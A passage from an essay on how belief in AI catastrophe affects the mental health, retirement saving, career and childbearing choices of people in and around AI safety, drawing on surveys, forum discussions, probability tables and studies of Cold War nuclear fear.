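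All this looks like chronic strain. People keep working, but they rest badly and enjoy their work less. One respondent described swinging between frantic overwork and being "deeply burnt out and procrastinating". *What happens after we bring people into AI safety*, a 2026 essay on the EA Forum, describes similar strain. Its author spent the summer at Constellation, a workspace shared by people from many of the main AI safety organisations, and saw "a fair amount of burnout" there. The author worries that the field plans carefully for recruiting people and much less for what happens to them afterwards.

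The survey may have missed the people who were most unwell. Former workers could take part, but those who quit with severe depression may have stopped reading the forum and never seen the invitation. The phrase "very few" also doesn't have to mean that respondents were healthier than average. According to Dreisoerner and colleagues, between 8% and 17% of young adults in the general population score above the usual cut-off for depression. At the lower rate, about six people in a group of 80 would score above it, and Greenberg might fairly have called that very few.

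Strain that falls short of illness can still reduce how much work people get done. For the EA Forum post, an AI model, Claude Fable 5, estimated that the field loses 6–7% of its total output to mental health problems, with an 80% chance that the true figure lies between about 3% and 13%. The post's author had only skimmed the model's working. The estimate would be about right if the 52% who reported at least moderate harm each lost an eighth of their output, but nobody has measured how much they lose. A full account would also have to include the extra hours that people work because they think the stakes are enormous.

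### Six patterns from a psychotherapist

Igor Ivanov, a psychotherapist who works with people in AI safety, wrote in 2023 that their problems went well beyond doomerism. He described six patterns and illustrated each with a case, changing details to keep the person anonymous.

Alex, an engineer at a start-up that fights ageing, expects AI either to destroy humanity or to create a utopia in which nobody ages. He decides his job is pointless and quits, and wonders whether he should bother to invest, exercise or floss. His trouble has more to do with short timelines than with a high p(doom), because the utopia would make his work as pointless as extinction would.

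Bella is an anxious person who recently learned that nobody knows how to align a superhuman AI. She can't tell whether she has one year left or five, and feels she can do nothing about it. Her therapist treats the fear as irrational, which makes her feel more alone with it.

Chang studies the inner workings of AI models at an AI lab. The subject has become his identity, and he has a tattoo of a paperclip, a reference to a thought experiment in which an AI destroys the world to make more paperclips. He lives far from the cities where most AI safety people work, and his relatives are politely uninterested.

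Dmitry, an undergraduate, works on AI safety or thinks about it all the time. He burns out without realising it, then becomes depressed because he can't work.

Ezra has just graduated and wants an AI safety job, but the other candidates seem so brilliant that he can hardly bring himself to apply. When he does, every organisation rejects him. He has bills to pay, so he takes a job elsewhere and is sad about it.

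Francesca, an academic computer scientist, thinks the arguments that AI could cause human extinction are solid. But many leading machine learning scientists think people who worry about it are weirdos, and the social pressure makes her doubt her judgement.

Of Ivanov's six cases, only Alex and Bella suffer fairly directly from the belief. A job offer would probably end Ezra's distress, whatever his p(doom), and plenty of medical students and junior lawyers have problems like Dmitry's. Chang is the only one of the six who clearly has a job in AI safety. If these cases are typical, some of the people the field makes unhappiest don't work in it, and a survey of its workers would miss them.

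Ivanov's patterns are useful as a list of things to look for, but nobody knows whether they are typical. He saw only people who sought therapy, so his cases can't show how common these problems are among people who never seek help, and he gave no counts even for his own clients. A therapist who specialises in one profession also tends to see its problems as specific to it.

### The case for blaming the stakes

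For her interview with Greenberg, Rodriguez talked to a couple of therapists who mostly treat people working on existential risks. They described a typical course. Newcomers often feel a kind of high because they have discovered something important that few people are working on. Later they can slip into what she calls a "chronic, low-grade emergency state", compulsively checking the news and feeling unable to slow down. After some years this becomes burnout or a growing suspicion that nothing they do will matter.

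Some of this strain is hard to explain without the stakes. One of Greenberg's respondents wrote that the need in the world is effectively unlimited, so "no amount of work registers as enough". The stakes also make disagreements more damaging. Some of the therapists' patients have grown apart from close friends over questions such as whether safety work at a company like OpenAI reduces the danger or adds to it.

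But fear of death was the least common of the nine problems, at 22%, and only about 9% of people mentioned it when Greenberg's team asked them to describe their difficulties in their own words. It should be more common if the thought of extinction were distressing people directly, though how common a problem is doesn't show how badly it affects those who have it. The belief could still do much of its harm indirectly, by making people feel guilty about resting, which would fit the high figures for guilt and for difficulty switching off.

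Working on the problem may protect people from some of the distress the belief causes. Some respondents said their anxiety fell once they started, because doing something small was more bearable than passive dread. If that is common, Bella is worse off than Chang, and the content writer who spent her free time looking up other people's p(doom) was worse off than most AI safety researchers. The evidence is weak, because people whose anxiety rose may have left the field, but it suggests that people who work on the danger don't necessarily suffer most.

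### The case for blaming the job

Bene, a commenter on the EA Forum who does not work in AI safety, thinks that the stakes are partly to blame for the strain, but distrusts that explanation because it is more flattering than blaming long hours, ambitious colleagues and the lack of a permanent contract. Bene asked a chatbot for equivalent figures on early-career academics, who seldom believe that human survival depends on their work, and the rates it gave looked similar.

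A flattering explanation can still be true, so whether to believe this one depends largely on those figures. The ones that can be traced to their sources are mostly accurate, but the chatbot used them to answer questions about things they don't measure.

The chatbot compared the 68% of Greenberg's respondents who had difficulty switching off with a figure of 78% for PhD students. But according to Inside Higher Ed, that figure is the share of students in a 2019 survey who ranked maintaining work–life balance among their top five concerns, which they could do without being very worried about it. When Nature surveyed graduate students in 2022, 41% said they were very concerned about work–life balance. The chatbot also cited the 49% of students who reported a long-hours culture, but that question was about their university, so students who didn't work long hours themselves could still say yes.

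The loneliness figures are also poorly matched. In *Doctoral researchers' mental health and PhD training satisfaction*, Naumann, Matyjek and colleagues (2022) found that almost 25% of 222 doctoral researchers were severely lonely, but the survey took place during a pandemic lockdown in Germany. Greenberg's 32% includes any loneliness that respondents thought worth mentioning, and comes from a year without lockdowns.

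The pandemic also affects the figures on quitting. The chatbot was right that 51% of postdocs had considered leaving research because of their mental health, but the survey took place in 2020, when about six in ten of them thought the pandemic had damaged their careers. PhD Network Netherlands' *Nearly half of PhD students have an increased risk* is a fairer comparison. Of the 1,601 PhD candidates surveyed, 40% were considering quitting. Greenberg's 45% includes people who had only thought of cutting back, so the Dutch students seem at least as likely as Greenberg's respondents to consider leaving.

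*Factors associated with the mental health of early-career dementia researchers* (2026) cites a review in which 27% of academic staff regularly experienced burnout. Greenberg's figure is higher, at 59%, but it includes every respondent who had "some experience" of burnout.

The chatbot's pairing is most misleading on depression and anxiety, the comparison that matters most. The chatbot used figures from *Systematic review and meta-analysis of depression, anxiety, and suicidal ideation* (Satinsky, Kimura and colleagues, 2021), which estimated that 24% of PhD students had clinically significant symptoms of depression and 17% had those of anxiety. The more recent review by Dreisoerner and colleagues, which covers 138,446 people, puts both at about 30%. Results from single studies vary widely. In *Exploring relationships between self-compassion, impostor phenomenon, and mental health among doctoral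 students*, 57% scored above the cut-off for depression.

All of these studies used screening questionnaires, so their results should be compared with the share of Greenberg's respondents who seemed to have a disorder, not with the 29% who ticked "hopelessness or depression" on a list. Greenberg said very few seemed to have a disorder. On that comparison, people working on high-impact problems look considerably healthier than early-career academics. The comparison is shaky because Greenberg gave no number and may have used a stricter cut-off. Screening questionnaires pick out about twice as many people with depression as clinical interviews do, according to Satinsky and colleagues. Still, the comparison doesn't support the idea that working on extinction makes people unusually ill, and it undermines Bene's claim that the rates are similar.

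Academic research establishes that most of the complaints on Greenberg's list are common without any belief in doom. Dreisoerner and colleagues describe an academic culture of overwork, blurred boundaries and guilt about taking breaks. *Personal, social and relational predictors of UK postgraduate researcher mental health problems* reports that depression and anxiety among British postgraduate researchers were associated with longer hours, loneliness, perfectionism and imposter thoughts. So if an AI safety researcher is burnt out, feels like an imposter and can't enjoy a day off, those symptoms alone don't show that a high p(doom) is the cause.

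### How insecure is the work?

Another commenter drew the opposite conclusion from the same comparison. Academics have low pay, too many rivals and no job security, the commenter argued, whereas AI safety is well funded. If AI safety workers are just as unhappy, something else must be hurting them, and the obvious candidate is the subject matter.

This argument works only if jobs in AI safety are secure. Nobody has published a proper census of the field's contracts, but Bene replied with figures suggesting that many people move from one short contract to the next. By one estimate, organisations devoted to AI safety had about 1,100 full-time jobs in 2025. Organisers of training programmes expected to offer 2,000 to 2,500 research fellowships in 2026. The two numbers aren't directly comparable, since the first is probably too low and many fellowships last only nine to twelve weeks, but the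 field clearly has far more entry positions than permanent jobs.

Fellows therefore have to keep applying. Among 647 people who had completed one of nine fellowships, about a fifth had done at least one other. MATS, a well-known research fellowship, accepted about 15% of applicants around 2024 and has more recently accepted 4–7%. About three-quarters of its fellows go on to an extension of six to twelve months. MATS followed up one group of 18 fellows, too few to generalise from, five months after their extensions ended. About three had jobs at established organisations, another three were unemployed, and most of the others were doing independent research or a PhD.

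Academics find this kind of insecurity hard. In *How is your thesis going?*, PhD students scored 8.76 on a measure of job insecurity, compared with 5.67 for employees of small and medium-sized German companies, and more than 80% worried about the lack of permanent posts. Postdocs tend to have contracts that last for years, while an AI safety fellow may be looking for the next position within weeks of starting. Some fellowships pay well, which probably helps.

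None of this proves that insecurity causes the strain in AI safety. Dreisoerner and colleagues suspect that structural causes such as short contracts matter most in academia, mainly because personal characteristics explained so little of the distress, but they did not test whether better contracts reduce it. Senior staff at Anthropic, who have secure and very well-paid jobs, are more worried than junior staff, according to Samuel Marks, though that doesn't mean they are burnt out.

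The two explanations, belief and job insecurity, also overlap. Somebody who expects superhuman AI within three years may see little reason to hold out for a permanent contract, and may instead accept a twelve-week fellowship, move to Berkeley and work through the weekend. If the insecure job then leads to burnout, the belief is part of the cause too, and there is no good way to say which is to blame. Employers could still offer longer contracts, which might relieve the strain even if nobody's estimate of the risk changed.

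### What comparison would separate the explanations?

A useful study would compare people within the field. If the belief is to blame, the most strained researchers among those with permanent jobs should be the ones with a high p(doom) and short timelines. If job insecurity is to blame, fellows should be more strained than permanent staff with the same p(doom), and should recover when they find a permanent job.

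Comparing AI safety researchers with two other groups would help show whether the belief is to blame for their strain. Machine-learning researchers at universities do similar work, often on temporary contracts, and many of them do not expect a catastrophe. Animal welfare campaigners think the stakes of their work are enormous but don't expect to be among the victims. If the campaigners felt as guilty and exhausted as the AI safety researchers, the moral burden would be a better explanation than the prospect of extinction.

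Clearer Thinking invited both AI safety workers and animal welfare workers, so its survey may already contain some of the relevant answers, but about 80 people are too few to split into two groups and compare. Researchers would need about 160 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting a difference between, say, 30% burnt out in one and 45% in the other. They would also need to give everyone the same established questionnaires, and to recruit from staff lists so that unhappy workers were no more likely to take part than contented ones.

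The study would also have to be longitudinal, since exhaustion can lead to losing a job as well as result from it. Two kinds of event would make this easier. Fellowships reject many applicants who were almost good enough, and comparing them with those who barely got in would show how getting a place affects people with similar beliefs. Occasionally, a new AI model also shortens many researchers' timelines within a week without changing their contracts. If strain rose sharply after such a release, insecure work would be a poor explanation, though longer hours could be to blame if the release had also made everyone work later.

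## What does a high p(doom) do to saving, study and career plans?

Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, hasn't paid into his 401(k), an American workplace retirement account with tax breaks, for about ten years. He opened it when he was an engineer at Google. Gioino (2026), in *Ex–Google engineer Nate Soares hasn’t added to his 401(k) in a decade*, reports that Soares doesn't save for retirement at all and thinks humanity more likely than not has less than a decade left.

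Rob Price found similar people for a Business Insider feature, republished in Chinese as Huxiu's *他们不交社保了，还准备把储蓄都花光* (2026). Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told him that he has less money each year. A safety researcher who asked to be called Henry thinks there is about a 50% chance that AI will threaten everyone's survival within a few years. He gives a third of his income to AI safety charities, but he is still planning for the future. He is building a shelter against engineered diseases for under $10,000, including three years' food.

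At a London party in 2022, an AI alignment researcher told a British policy worker that nobody at his organisation paid more than the minimum into a pension, because they all doubted they would need it. The policy worker spent the next few weeks wondering whether to cut his own contributions. When he described this on the EA Forum, several people replied that they were still paying in. One suggested that people trying to prevent a catastrophe could think of their pension as a performance bonus. But an Australian regretted every dollar they had saved for retirement. Their best guess about when superhuman AI would arrive had hardly changed, but they no longer thought it could take several decades.

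Some people make smaller changes. In another forum discussion, one person had opted out of a workplace pension, while another was still saving for retirement but spending more on parties with friends. A 34-year-old had given up anti-ageing supplements, which would take decades to show any benefit. Another person had lowered their savings target from 70% of their income to 30–50%, which is still high.

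Nobody seems to have counted how many people with a high p(doom) have stopped saving. Forum discussions attract people with something to report, and journalists look for striking cases, so both probably exaggerate how common it is. That November, Annapurna (2026) asked on LessWrong, a forum where much of the AI safety community writes, *Has anyone here stopped saving for retirement?* The first two people to reply argued against stopping.

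### What are the chances of reaching retirement?

After the September warnings, the question reached the national press in The Irish Times' *If AI has a '10% chance' of killing us all by 2030* (2026), whose headline ends "should I invest in a pension?" The answer depends on how large the danger is, when it comes and how long it lasts.

Suppose a person puts the chance of catastrophe within T years at P, and thinks the danger is the same every year. Their chance of surviving T years is 1 − P. To survive 2T years, they must get through the same danger twice, so the chance is (1 − P)². In general, the chance of surviving t years is (1 − P)^(t/T).

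A 30-year-old who plans to retire at 65 is planning 35 years ahead. If the chance of catastrophe is 10% per decade, the chance of getting through those 35 years without one is 0.9 to the power of 3.5, or about 69%. The table also gives the chance of avoiding catastrophe for 18 years, the time a baby born today will take to grow up. The last column assumes that all the risk falls within the next ten years.

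| Chance of catastrophe in the next ten years | Survive 18 years, constant risk | Survive 35 years, constant risk | Survive either period, if the danger passes after ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 83% | 69% | 90% |
| 25% | 60% | 37% | 75% |
| 50% | 29% | 9% | 50% |

A 10% chance of catastrophe by 2030 is much worse than a 10% chance within a decade. If the danger continued at the same rate after 2030, the 30-year-old would have only about a 40% chance of reaching 65.

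Constant risk is a reasonable assumption for nuclear war, since a war that doesn't happen this year could still happen next year. It fits AI less well, because if the first superintelligence turns out to be aligned, it might prevent anyone from building a dangerous one, and the danger would largely be over.

A p(doom) of 50% also often reflects doubt about the arguments. Someone might be evenly split between thinking that AI will almost certainly kill everyone within ten years and thinking that the worry is a mistake. If they are still alive in ten years, the worry was probably a mistake, and they can expect to reach retirement. Their chance of needing a pension is therefore close to 50%, far higher than the 9% in the table.

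### When is it worth saving?

If a 30-year-old invests $100 and earns 5% a year above inflation, the money will be worth about $552 in today's dollars at 65. On average, investing the $100 beats spending it now if the chance of being alive and needing the money is above 100/552, or about 18%. This calculation ignores ordinary causes of death.

A person with a p(doom) of 10% over ten years should clearly keep saving. At 50%, the answer depends on what happens after the first decade. If the danger passes, the chance of reaching 65 is far above the 18% needed to justify the investment, but if it continues at the same rate, the chance is only about 9%. Many employers add to what their staff pay in, however. An employer who matched every dollar would lower the break-even chance to 9%, so saving would roughly break even even if the danger continued. Money also tends to matter more to a 70-year-old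 with no income than to a well-paid engineer of 30, which is another reason to save.

So Soares' decision doesn't follow from a p(doom) of just over 50%. It would make sense if he put the chance of catastrophe within a decade above about 82%, or expected the danger to last for decades, or thought survivors would have no use for money.

Many people who stop saving seem to do so for that last reason. *Retirement Accounts and Short Timelines* (Jeff Kaufman, 2024) describes people who think AI will most likely either kill everyone or make everyone so rich that pensions are unnecessary. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 50% and of abundance at 40% has, by their own estimate, only a 10% chance of needing their savings. Someone with a low p(doom) might also stop saving if they had short timelines and thought abundance was likely enough.

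But AI could also make savings more important. If it takes over most paid work, people who own nothing may have no way to earn a living. *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025) models an economy in which a household's wealth determines how much AI labour it will control. Each household saves heavily to get a larger share, but because they all do, nobody's share grows. One person who replied to Annapurna argued more simply that someone who fears ending up in a permanent underclass should hold on to their savings.

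Kaufman thinks the chance of needing money in old age is large enough to plan for, and that American retirement accounts are less restrictive than people assume. With a Roth 401(k), which people pay into from taxed income, savers can often move their contributions to another account and withdraw them without penalty. They can sometimes withdraw the investment gains early too, such as in cases of hardship. Savers can therefore usually keep access to their money without giving up the tax breaks, and the accounts also offer some protection from creditors. Access is more limited in Britain, where most people cannot draw on a private pension until they are 55, or 57 from 2028.

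### Mowshowitz's case for a normal life

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thinks that AI will very probably destroy everything of value if anybody builds a superhuman system soon. He still tells worried readers to save nearly as much for retirement as they otherwise would. His essay *AI: Practical Advice for the Worried* argues that "Normal Life is Worth Living", and worth preparing for, even for people with a very high p(doom).

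One reason is that the future might be normal. Mowshowitz thought that AI progress might stall for lack of training data, or that regulation might stop AI from changing daily life much. Progress since then has made a stall look less likely, which weakens that part of his case.

His other reasons are stronger because they concern the years before any catastrophe. He thinks living as though there were no tomorrow is fun for a day or perhaps a month, then feels empty. People who are unprepared for an ordinary future will worry about it as it approaches, and will find it harder to admit they were wrong about AI because they would have to face what they have thrown away. He points out that even a decade is long enough for these problems to affect someone. Exhausted, broke people are also less able to help if they later get a chance to reduce the danger.

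Mowshowitz gives no data for these psychological claims, and admits that people differ. He does accept modest changes, such as doing the most important things on a bucket list early and giving fun a somewhat higher priority. A contributor to one of the forum discussions planned to visit some climbing crags while there was still time.

Mowshowitz argues most firmly against debt. People sometimes challenge doomers to prove their sincerity by borrowing as much as they can, since they don't expect to have to repay it. He replies that a loan due in 2033 gives the borrower more to spend only if they don't plan to repay it, because anyone who does must start saving well before then. Even someone who was sure that AI would kill everyone by 2050 would probably still be alive when many of their debts came due. He makes an exception for mortgages, which are cheap and have tax advantages.

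People who raise this challenge also confuse believing that the world will end soon with believing that it might. It is inconsistent to keep paying into a pension while saying that the world will definitely end in three years, but someone who says that it might end, and that nobody knows when, has good reason both to pay into a pension and to campaign for AI regulation. The followers of the preacher Harold Camping who spent their savings before the date he had set for Judgement Day in 2011 were consistent, but they left themselves with nothing if he was wrong.

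### Degrees, jobs and bridges

Alex, the engineer in Igor Ivanov's case study, wondered whether exercise and flossing were still worth it. The physicist Richard Feynman had similar thoughts after helping to build the atomic bomb. He remembered that soon after Hiroshima he saw people building bridges and thought they were crazy, because he expected another war to destroy them. Decades later the bridges were still standing, and he was glad that the builders hadn't thought as he did.

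Feynman's story doesn't show that such fears are always mistaken, because nobody would be repeating it if there had been a nuclear war in 1962. But the builders would have been right to build even if his fear had been reasonable, because a bridge is useful from the day it opens and would have repaid much of its cost within a few years. Alex treats flossing and exercise like a pension, but these also have early benefits. They can prevent toothache and improve sleep long before retirement.

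Many degrees would still be worthwhile even with a 50% chance of catastrophe every decade. A student starting a four-year course would have about a 76% chance of living to finish it. A graduate would then have, on average, between 13 and 14 years to use the degree, in a working life that might otherwise last 40. A long medical training would be harder to justify, at least for someone who didn't enjoy it.

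Enjoying the present matters more if the future will be short. In 2021 a PhD student in machine learning told the same British policy worker that he was horrified by the thought that AI would kill him. Nobody in his lab took the danger seriously, which made him feel lonely and "a bit crazy". A year later he had left the PhD and felt much better, though he still thought AI would probably kill him. Leaving may have been an excellent decision whatever his p(doom), since he was miserable in the PhD. The policy worker also wondered how much of his misery came from the pandemic lockdowns.

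Most people who change their education plans because of AI are probably thinking about jobs. *Nearly 1 in 3 College Students Are Changing Careers Over AI* (Stillman, 2026) describes an August 2026 survey of students worried about what AI would do to their prospects. *One In Seven American Parents Has Already Slashed College Savings* (Prior, 2026) attributes the cuts to fears about AI and employment. Neither figure is evidence about doom beliefs, because a student who expects AI to take every accounting job may drop out of an accounting degree and still expect to live a long life.

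The American teenagers who expected to die young are a more relevant comparison, and they more often ended their education at high school. But unlike most of them, a computer science student who drops out of a good university because of AI risk may have a well-paid job to go to.

People who already have jobs report different changes. One forum contributor with a wife and child in Boston was spending two-thirds of his time in San Francisco for his career, and said he would probably have settled in Boston if he had still expected AI to take 30 years. Another dropped research projects that seemed too slow to matter. A third had considered giving up a plan to make money before working on AI safety, but the idea of having no savings made them more anxious.

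People who expect short timelines may still be right to spend years training before they try to help, even if they think the training will probably come too late. Someone preparing a guide to AI careers estimated that people could have about ten times as much influence in the 2030s if they first built up their skills or an organisation. If that is right, training is worth it as long as there is more than a 10% chance of finishing in time. The tenfold figure is a rough guess, and it will be too high for people who already have useful skills. Mowshowitz adds that people who rush into AI jobs to help often end up making AI more powerful, which from their own point of view is worse than doing nothing.

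### Did fear of nuclear war reduce saving?

Mowshowitz repeats a story that employees of the RAND Corporation, who planned American nuclear strategy, saved nothing for retirement because they expected to die before reaching it. He gives no source, but economists have looked for the same behaviour in the general population.

In *Saving and the Fear of Nuclear War*, the economist Joel Slemrod (1986) tested the idea that people who expect a catastrophic war have less reason to save. He added a measure of the nuclear threat to a standard equation for explaining how much Americans had saved since the Second World War. Some tests used the Doomsday Clock, which the editors of the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists move closer to midnight when they think the danger has grown, and others used the amount of press coverage of nuclear war. In every test, a greater threat went with a substantially lower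 rate of private saving.

Slemrod rightly did not consider this conclusive. The clock reflects the views of a few editors, who didn't move it during the Cuban missile crisis, when ordinary people were terrified. By 1986 they had moved it only about a dozen times, so anything else that changed at around the same times, such as inflation or tax policy, could have produced the result. Press coverage is a better guide to what the public was hearing, but results based on it could also be due to other events.

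*Fear of Nuclear War and Intercountry Differences in the Rate of Saving*, a 1990 study, compared nineteen countries and also linked greater fear to less saving. With so few countries, this is weak evidence that fear reduces saving, because countries differ in many other ways, including how generous their state pensions are.

Data on individuals avoid some of these problems. *Diminished Expectations of Nuclear War and Increased Personal Savings* (Russett and Slemrod, 1992) used telephone surveys of Americans from April and October 1990. People with a greater fear that nuclear war was likely were less often saving and more often drawing down their savings. They also planned to save less in future, relative to their current saving. The link remained after the researchers adjusted for many demographic, economic and psychological differences.

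This is the closest anyone has come to testing whether a doom belief changes what people do with their money, and the results suggest that it does. But each survey questioned people only once, so money trouble may have made some of them gloomier about the world. The Cold War was also ending, so people who still feared nuclear war in 1990 may have been unusual, and Iraq invaded Kuwait between the two surveys. Nuclear war also differs from extinction, since many people expected survivors, who might still have needed savings.

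Russett and Slemrod cite Gallup polls in which the share of Americans who saw at least a 50% chance of a world war within ten years fell from 52% at the end of 1983 to 29% in 1989. If this fear had a large effect on saving, Americans should have saved much more as it faded, but their personal saving rate fell during the 1990s. Rising share prices, which made many households feel richer, may explain why. Fear of war could still have discouraged saving in the 1980s, but its effect was evidently too small to outweigh that of rising share prices.

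## Should people who expect catastrophe have children, and do they?

Someone who stops paying into a pension at 30 can start again at 40 if the world is still there, but someone who decides against children may not get another chance, and someone who has a child can't undo it. Yoreth (2022) raised the problem on LessWrong in December 2022, in *Is the AI timeline too short to have children*. Yoreth had always wanted children and was reaching the age to have them, but AI seemed to be coming sooner, and the thought of having a child had become distressing. They asked whether the child would suffer if AI killed everyone, whether that would be the parent's fault, and how anyone could look at a baby without mourning its death from the first day.

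People who expect catastrophe may have several separate worries about having children. If a short life is well worth having, creating one may be fair to the child, but the parents could still be miserable waiting for the catastrophe. And a researcher confident that both child and parents would be happy might still worry about losing years of work on preventing the catastrophe.

### Is it fair to the child?

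In *Raising children on the eve of AI* (2024), Julia Wise, a mother who writes about effective altruism, says she thinks a reasonably happy person is better off having their life cut short than never living at all. She thinks most children are having a pretty good time from about the age of one, so even another five, ten or twenty years would be very worthwhile for hers. When she asked her older children, they said they were glad to be alive even if humans don't last much longer.

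The children's answer is weak evidence, because children have reasons to give their mother that answer, and people who decided against having children have none to ask. Wise also admits that there are no good data on children's happiness. But it doesn't take much data to believe that most small children in safe homes enjoy their lives.

Yoreth doubted that this enjoyment would count. Childhood joy seemed to them inseparable from hope for the future, so a doomed child's happiness might be false. The people who replied mostly disagreed. One parent of a toddler remembered being happy as a child about books and games, without thinking about the future. An employee of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who was having a child that year, was almost offended on young children's behalf. They are surely right about four-year-olds, but a fifteen-year-old who is choosing subjects and imagining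 a career depends more on having a future, and can learn about the predicted catastrophe from the news.

A deeper disagreement is about whether anyone benefits from being created. Wise compares a short life with no life and prefers the short one. Someone could reply that a child who never exists misses nothing, whereas a child who dies at eight loses a great deal, so the early death counts against having the child and the happy years don't count in favour. The philosopher David Benatar holds a view of this kind. *Should you have children*, a survey of 26 LessWrong posts on family planning, describes him as holding that the unborn have an interest in avoiding suffering but none in enjoying anything. Since every life includes some suffering, Benatar concludes that nobody should ever have children, however likely catastrophe is. Anyone who thinks ordinary parents do nothing wrong by having children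 has to let the good years count for something, and can then ask how many are enough.

Wise's threshold of five years is low. Even if the chance of catastrophe is 50% per decade, a baby has about a 71% chance of reaching five. The chance of reaching 18 is only 29%, or 50% if the danger passes after the first ten years. If the chance of catastrophe is 10% per decade, the chance of reaching 18 is 83%.

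These figures matter less if something worse than death could happen. Wise says her argument assumes death is the worst case, and that she hasn't properly thought through dystopia or torture. One person told Yoreth that if AI kills everyone, it will most likely do so quickly, but that is a guess. Some experts fear engineered diseases and attacks on infrastructure, which could take weeks or months. Another forum user worried that a child might "suffer unimaginably". A parent who takes that possibility seriously has a stronger reason to hesitate than one who fears a sudden death, even if they think such suffering is much less likely.

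### Didn't earlier parents face worse odds?

Some of the replies to Yoreth pointed out that parents used to have children knowing that many of them would die. In most societies before modern medicine, roughly half of all children did die before adulthood. The blog essay *Please Don't Give Up On Having Kids Because Of Climate Change* says that 500 years ago about 40% died before age five. It gives no source, but the number is in line with the broader estimate.

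By that standard, a baby's odds are tolerable under many predictions of doom. A 25% chance of catastrophe per decade implies a 60% chance of reaching 18, slightly better than in 1500. At 50% per decade, the odds of reaching 18 are clearly worse than in 1500, though the odds of reaching five are better.

The fact that people in 1500 had children doesn't show that they found the odds acceptable, since they had no reliable contraception and many needed children to work and to support them in old age. But hardly anybody thinks those parents wronged their children by having them. The essay makes this point about climate change, arguing that anyone who thinks life in a rich country will soon be too grim for children is implying that nobody before 1900 should have had any. As an argument about fairness to the child, it also works for AI, at least if the catastrophe is quick.

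The comparison with past child mortality is less comforting for parents. One reader noted that smallpox killed children separately, while AI would kill them all together. If a couple in 1500 had four children, each with an independent 50% chance of growing up, they had about a 6% chance of losing all four. A couple today who put the chance of extinction at 50% face, by their own estimate, a 50% chance of losing all their children. The parents would die too, so any grieving would have to happen beforehand.

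People also had children throughout the Cold War, and the essay's author is grateful that their own parents did. Wise has a friend whose parents asked a priest in the 1980s whether they could have a child despite the risk of nuclear war, and the priest said yes. These stories always end well because only people whose parents had them, and whose world survived, can tell them. The essay concludes from its own example that a 1% risk of apocalypse is fine, but this gives little guidance to someone who estimates the risk at 25%.

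### Could the parents bear it?

One parent answered Yoreth's question about mourning from the first day by saying they didn't. Their daughter would almost certainly die eventually, with or without AI, but they found plenty else about her to celebrate. They saw no reason to focus on her death "if it isn't imminent" and they couldn't do much about it. That condition is the difficulty for someone who expects a catastrophe within ten years. Unlike most parents, they expect their children to die within their own lifetime, and soon.

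Parents who went ahead report different experiences. One, whose first child was three months old, told Wise that they hadn't anticipated the "psychological weight" of badly wanting to give her a good world and feeling incapable of ensuring it. Another wrote that a month after their first baby was born they suddenly felt that "if the world ended tomorrow, it would have been worth it". One person could have both feelings. Neither parent is typical of everyone who faces the choice, because people who expect to find the dread unbearable are more likely to stay childless.

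As for guilt, one of Yoreth's correspondents pointed out that a parent doesn't know the catastrophe will happen, only that it might. All parents create someone who might suffer and will probably die, so on this view AI adds to a risk they were already taking. This defence gets weaker as p(doom) rises, and a parent who was 95% sure could hardly use it. But even that parent would be responsible only for creating a life that ended in the catastrophe, not for the catastrophe itself, and creating such a life is wrong only if it isn't worth having.

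Parents of babies lose sleep, money and free time, and many find parenting more rewarding as the child grows. One reply advised estimating when the rewards start to outweigh the effort, then checking whether that date comes before the expected catastrophe. According to another, new parents often live in a way that is sustainable for a year or three but would be bad if it lasted forever. Anyone who thinks disaster may well be two years away therefore has a good reason not to spend those years pregnant or with an infant.

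This reasoning is sound, but only if catastrophe is expected very soon. Even if the risk of catastrophe were 50% per decade, a couple who conceived today would have about a 77% chance of seeing their child turn three. The reasoning also assumes that the first years are mostly a burden, but the parent of the month-old baby plainly didn't find them so.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told Yoreth that he didn't think there was a clear answer, but that he had no second child because his estimate of the chance of superhuman AI by 2040 had risen from 30% to over 70%. He added that his timelines had since become even shorter, and ended with a crying face. His work may also have been part of the reason. In the remark that follows his figures in the thread, the writer says that much depends on whether a person is helping to reduce AI risk and whether a child would seriously get in the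 way, and thinks both are true in their own case. Kokotajlo presumably also thought that superhuman AI was fairly likely to go badly, since a 70% chance of its arrival isn't a 70% chance of death.

### What if the forecast is wrong?

A person who gives up having children because of AI may regret it for the rest of their life if no catastrophe comes. One reply asked Yoreth to imagine this.

This is a good reason not to treat a p(doom) of 50% as 100%. But people sometimes also use it to discount the estimate, which counts the same doubt twice. Someone who says 50% has already allowed for an even chance of no catastrophe. If they think they have been too confident in the arguments, they should lower the number.

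Forecasts change, sometimes quickly. *Daniel Kokotajlo on AI 2027* reports that when Kokotajlo published AI 2027, a scenario describing how superintelligence might arrive, his median forecast was 2027. He later moved it to 2029, and put 10–20% on AI progress stalling for a long time. A two-year delay makes little difference to a child who needs eighteen years to grow up, but a long stall might let the child reach adulthood before the danger arrived.

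One compromise is to delay having children until the risk is clearer. Mo Gawdat, a former chief business officer at Google X, told prospective parents to wait until AI was better controlled, according to the OECD's *AI Expert Mo Gawdat Warns Against Having Children Due to AI Risks* (2023). Three and a half years later, even Anthropic's alignment lead says the company has no plan for aligning superintelligence, and a woman who took Gawdat's advice at 37 is now 40 or 41. A 25-year-old who expects the outcome to be settled within five years loses little by waiting. One LessWrong user suggested that people with short timelines could have children even later than usual, because a friendly superintelligence would presumably find ways to extend fertility. That plan fails if superintelligence takes thirty years to arrive and then turns out well, because the couple would have survived but missed their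 chance to have children.

In a 2023 discussion summarised in *Should you have children*, one person argued that AI needn't affect the decision, because having children is great if AI goes well, and if it kills everyone quickly, it doesn't matter whether you had them. This leaves out the harm to a child who dies at seven, and any years the parents spend in dread. It also leaves out the good years, which are the main reason to have a child who may die young.

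### Does a child take time from preventing the catastrophe?

Most people could not do much to prevent an AI catastrophe even if they had no children. Zvi Mowshowitz advises worried readers to live a normal life and to have children. He says that he "would much rather exist for a bit than never exist at all", that children give their parents something to protect, and that there is a limit to how much creative work anyone can do in a day. He makes a possible exception for a very small number of people who are uniquely placed to reduce the danger, but assures readers that they are not among them.

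Two people who work in AI safety debated the question online in February 2021. *Anna and Oliver discuss Children and X-Risk* (2021), the announcement on LessWrong, sets out their positions. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum, thought that reducing existential risk would take very ambitious plans, and that people tend to stop attempting them once they have children. Parents are also less free to change plans or experiment.

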